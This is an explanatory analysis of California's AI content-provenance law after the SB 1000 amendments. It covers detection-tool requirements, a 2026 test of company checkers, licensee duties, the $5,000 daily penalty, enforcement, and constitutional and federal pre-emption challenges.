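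It is less clear whether Google meets the API requirement. Search Engine Journal reported that Google's detection API was available only to select partners in May 2026. Google could argue that the Gemini app lets people run a check without visiting its website. That argument is stronger under the current text, which requires "technology, including" an API, than under the 2024 text, which required an API. But "including" more naturally means that an API must be part of the technology.

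Meta released a public checker for its Content Seal watermark in the summer of 2026. It accepts images, video and audio, and unlike OpenAI's web page, it lets users paste a public link. The checker missed many cropped images in a Reuters test, in which the crops left only a third to a half of each picture, as GDN Online reported. People often crop pictures that heavily before sharing them.

TikTok also launched a preview checker that summer for images and videos made with ByteDance's AI tools, including those in TikTok and the video editor CapCut.

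### Sending users to another organisation's tool

The current text lets a provider direct users to a third-party tool instead of building one. The tool must meet all the rules described above and be compatible with the provider's hidden marks. The provider must also make the tool clearly and conspicuously accessible through its AI system's user interface, so a link on a help page would probably not be enough.

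This option eases the burden on small providers of removing the one-million-user threshold. Someone who adapts an open-source image model could mark the output with C2PA metadata and link to an existing viewer. But a viewer that displays every field in a record might show a photographer's name without the required consent, which would disqualify it. The provider would also be relying on software it does not control, and could fall out of compliance if the viewer's owner changed it or shut it down.

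Google's detector is an obvious candidate for larger companies, but it may not meet the Act's requirement for a tool that can tell users whether a particular provider's system made the content. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, as partners whose content the detector can check, with Apple to follow. Google DeepMind illustrates the detector with a video flagged as made or edited with "Google AI", which names the company. But the website's FAQ, as Rijo describes it, says only that a positive result means some model using SynthID was probably involved. If Kakao's users were told only that, they could not tell its images from OpenAI's, and Kakao would still need another tool.

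### The August 2026 test

The news outlet Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests in August 2026 to see which companies had a working checker. They chose 13 companies:

- Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and Mistral
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok

Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detection tool. Of the companies that did, only one had a tool that recognised all the images from its own AI system. The missing tools are the more serious finding, because the 2024 text was in force and required every covered provider to have one. A company whose tool misses some images is not necessarily breaking the law, since neither version of the law sets an accuracy rate.

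The test does not prove that seven companies broke the law. Indicator used traffic estimates from Semrush and Similarweb to decide which companies had more than a million monthly users, and those estimates may differ from the companies' own figures. It also counted "dedicated" tools, but the Act does not require a standalone tool, so a check inside a chatbot might qualify. Only paying members can see the individual results, and the free summary does not name the seven companies.

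The findings also predate the third-party option, so a company that had no checker of its own in August could comply today by directing users to a suitable third-party checker. Since the test, Google has opened its detector to everyone, and Midjourney now offers a free checker for its ID tags.

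## Licensees, penalties and enforcement

Many companies build products on image or voice generators made by others. If one of these companies switches off the hidden mark, the public loses it even if the original provider was careful. Both versions of the Act therefore give providers some responsibility for their third-party licensees.

### The licensing rule in each version

The 2024 text required providers to include a contract term obliging licensees to keep the system capable of adding the hidden mark. If a provider discovered that a licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer do this, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

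The current text drops the contract term. Instead, the provider must notify the licensee of its duties under the Act when it grants the licence. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies with the Act, the provider has 72 hours from the discovery to do one of two things:

- end the licensee's authorisation to use the system
- warn the licensee that it is not complying, and that the provider must report it to the Attorney General if it does not put things right

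A licensee that receives the warning must either fix the system or stop using it and making it available, and must tell the provider within 96 hours which it did. If the provider hears nothing, or learns that the licensee did neither, the provider must report the licensee to the Attorney General.

An early draft of SB 1000 kept compulsory revocation and cut the deadline to 48 hours, according to a California Legislature analysis. The June draft allowed 72 hours and covered only identifiable licensees. TechNet told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that this still left developers to police their customers, and asked for duties that applied directly to licensees. The August amendments added the warning, which the Assembly's floor analysis in CalMatters calls "notice-and-cure". This gave TechNet part of what it wanted, since licensees now have their own duty to fix the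 system, but developers still have to report them.

Providers do not have to monitor their licensees. The 2024 text contained no such duty, and the current text expressly rules one out. A provider's duty to act depends on what it knows, so a provider that never checks its licensees' products is less likely to have to act than one that does. A journalist could trigger the duty by sending the provider proof of a breach.

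Both versions also limit the provider's duty to act to cases where the licensee "modified" the system. An app company could leave the generator unchanged and use separate software to strip the mark from each finished picture. It could then argue that it never modified the licensed system.

### One breach under both versions

Suppose a provider licenses its image generator to a greeting-card app, and the app's developers disable the hidden mark. The provider finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

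| | 2024 text: discovery on 10 August 2026 | Current text: discovery on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's deadline | Revoke the licence by 9 a.m. on Friday 14 August | End authorisation or send a warning by 9 a.m. on Thursday 12 November |
| What the app must do | Stop using the generator after revocation | After a warning, fix the generator or stop, and report back within 96 hours: by 9 a.m. on Monday 16 November if the warning arrived at the deadline |
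| If the app does nothing | A public lawyer can seek a court order against it | The provider must report it to the Attorney General |

The current text sets a shorter first deadline, but the warning route can take a week, so the app might produce unmarked cards for three days longer than under the 2024 text. That seems a reasonable trade for letting an app that made an honest mistake keep its licence. Under the 2024 text, the provider had to revoke the licence even if the app restored the mark within the hour.

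The current text sets no deadline for the provider's report to the Attorney General. It also expressly requires a licensee to stop using the generator only if the licensee has received a warning. If the provider ends a licensee's authorisation without a warning and the licensee keeps using the generator, the provider can sue over the licence, but it is unclear whether the provider must tell the Attorney General.

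### Models that anyone can download

The licensing rule works badly for open models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to copy. Under the 2024 text, a developer could write the marking term into a public licence but would have struggled to revoke the licence. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant irrevocable rights, and the developer may not know who has a copy.

Under the current text, a notice in the licence file probably satisfies the duty to inform licensees. The duty to act on a breach applies only to an "identifiable" licensee, a word the Act does not define. A company that advertises a product built on the model is identifiable, but someone who deletes the marking code at home is not. A pseudonymous account that uploads an unmarked version to a hosting site is harder to classify, because the developer may be able to message the account without knowing who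 owns it. The rule is meant to deliver a warning, so the better reading is that a licensee is identifiable if the developer can reach them.

Ending that person's authorisation would not delete any copies. Two other rules in the Act may do more. Because the Act has no user threshold, someone who publishes an altered model is probably a covered provider with their own duty to mark its output, and from 2027 hosting sites may not knowingly offer a model that lacks the marks. But neither rule applies to someone who runs an altered model on their own computer and posts only the pictures, as a determined forger probably would. That person's system is not open to the public, so they are not a covered provider.

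### The $5,000 penalty

Both versions set a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel (the lawyer for a county government) can sue for it. The Act also entitles a winning plaintiff, but not a winning provider, to reasonable legal fees and costs.

Each day that a covered provider is in violation counts as a separate violation. One continuing breach therefore costs:

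- 30 days × $5,000 = $150,000
- 365 days × $5,000 = $1,825,000

A single breach lasting all 59 days of the 2024 text's duties would have come to $295,000.

The penalty is a fixed amount regardless of the provider's size. A large AI company could pay $1,825,000 a year without much trouble, while $150,000 could ruin someone who adapted an open model as a hobby. The current text gives licensees, but not covered providers, a chance to fix a breach after a warning. A small provider therefore depends on the good judgment of the public lawyers who decide whom to sue.

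### Whether every unmarked image counts

The Act doesn't make clear whether a provider that leaves out the hidden mark commits one violation a day or one for every image.

The argument for counting images is that the penalty applies "per violation" and the current text requires a mark in "any image, video, or audio content", so each unmarked image looks like a separate violation. The daily rule would still have a purpose on this reading, because some breaches, such as having no detection tool, don't involve images. The argument is a little weaker under the 2024 text, which required a mark in "AI-generated image, video, or audio content", without the word "any".

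However, both versions of the Act provide that each day in violation "shall be deemed a discrete violation", which most naturally means that a continuing breach is counted by the day. If each image counted instead, at $5,000 per violation, a service that made 10,000 unmarked images a day would owe $1.5 billion over 30 days rather than $150,000. Courts would be reluctant to award that much, and the constitutional limits on excessive fines might prevent it.

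Legal commentary does little to settle whether violations are counted by day or by image. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's alert, and TechInformed both describe the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day a discrete violation. Both repeat the statute's wording without discussing images. The daily count is the better reading, but a cautious provider can't rely on it until a court rules.

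A provider might also break two duties at once, for example by neither marking its content nor offering a detection tool. The phrase "in violation of this chapter" suggests one penalty per day, but "per violation" could support two, which would double the 30-day total to $300,000. A court could accept two penalties per day much more easily than a penalty for every image.

### What licensees risk

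In the 2024 text, the penalty applied only to "a covered provider that violates this chapter". If a licensee kept using a system after the provider had revoked its licence, government lawyers could seek only an injunction (a court order to stop) and their legal fees.

Before the duties began, AB 853 changed the penalty clause to make any "violator" liable. As enacted, AB 853 also kept the separate clause on injunctions against licensees. From 2 August to 30 September 2026, a licensee could therefore argue that only the injunction clause applied to it.

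SB 1000 weakens that argument because it removed the injunction clause and kept the word "violator". A licensee that ignores a warning breaks a duty in the Act, and the $5,000 penalty is now the only remedy the Act provides. But each day counts as a separate violation only for covered providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, so a licensee that ignored a warning for 30 days might owe $5,000 rather than $150,000.

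Many licensees will not benefit from that gap. A licensee that rewrites a generator and offers it to Californians has arguably "produced" a publicly accessible system. That would make it a covered provider, and its violations would be counted daily. The low figure is more likely to apply to a business that uses an altered system internally.

Removing the injunction clause also leaves public lawyers without an express power under the Act to stop anyone from violating it. They could try suing under California's general Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices.

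### False claims about assistive technology

The current text sets a penalty of $50,000 per violation for a provider that falsely claims its system is designed primarily to be assistive technology. This penalty also accrues daily, so a false claim that lasted 30 days would cost $1.5 million. The provider could owe the ordinary penalty as well, because a system that doesn't qualify for the exemption still has to mark its output.

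The $50,000 penalty expires on 1 January 2029, when the exemption ends. The ban on false claims remains, but the Act expressly excludes it from the ordinary $5,000 penalty, so breaking the ban will then carry no penalty under the Act. This looks like a drafting mistake, although its effect may be small. From the same date, every hidden mark must convey whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology. A provider that put a false answer in the mark would arguably break the marking duty, which carries the $5,000 penalty.

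### Private suits and suits over the old rules

Neither version lets private individuals sue for the penalty, so someone who loses money to a scam that used an unmarked AI voice has no claim under the Act. By contrast, SB 1119, a law on companion chatbots passed in the same session as SB 1000, lets harmed children and their parents sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A private plaintiff might sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but would have to prove that they lost money because the hidden mark was missing, which would be hard.

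SB 1000 also ends any suit filed under the penalty section before 30 September 2026 over conduct that is lawful under the current text. For example, if a city attorney sued on 15 September because a provider offered users no visible label, the suit would have to end because the current text does not require providers to offer one. A suit over a missing hidden mark could continue.

Read literally, the clause does not cover a suit filed in October over a label missing in August. A court would probably reject that suit anyway, because it would be strange to end the September case and allow a later one over the same conduct.

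### Enforcement so far

No enforcement action under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because investigations often begin in private and the current text is two months old. An August test also found that several large companies had no apparent detection tool.

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has acted against AI companies on other grounds. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September over incidents involving its models. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the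 California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit shows he is willing to take a leading AI company to court, but cybersecurity incidents are more urgent than missing watermarks, and his office may treat them that way.

Legislative staff expected little extra enforcement work from SB 1000. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's estimate, reproduced by CalMatters, was "potential minor costs" to the state's Department of Justice. City attorneys and county counsels can act without waiting for the Attorney General.

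### Constitutional and federal challenges

A provider could argue that the Act violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. Courts often allow governments to require short factual disclosures about commercial products, and a system's name and the time it made a picture are facts of that kind. The visible label requirement, which the Legislature has since repealed, was harder to defend because the 2024 text made providers offer to label even a cropped photograph as AI-generated.

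Courts have blocked two California laws on election deepfakes, AB 2655 and AB 2839. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. X challenged it, and in 2025 a federal court struck down significant parts of it because federal law overrode them, according to Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws*. That ruling is a limited guide to this Act, because AB 2655 made platforms act on what their users posted, whereas a covered provider has to mark what its own system produces. The platform duties that begin in 2027 are closer to AB 2655, although they require platforms to display provenance data rather than judge whether a post is deceptive.

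The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the US Department of Justice to challenge them in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, including those requiring disclosures that might violate the First Amendment, according to *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block expected the most comprehensive laws in California and Colorado to be targets but was unsure whether the list would include watermarking and provenance laws.

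Another part of the order, more directly relevant to the Act, instructs the Federal Communications Commission to start a process to decide whether to adopt a federal AI transparency standard that would override state transparency laws, as the legal research group LawAI explains. The order also directs federal agencies to look for grants they can withhold from states whose AI laws the administration opposes. That could pressure California without invalidating the Act.

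The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that has contested each federal move since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is too broad as a general rule, because a federal agency can override state law when Congress has given it the authority, but it is doubtful that Congress has given the Federal Communications Commission such authority over image generators.

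Congress could override the Act. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.
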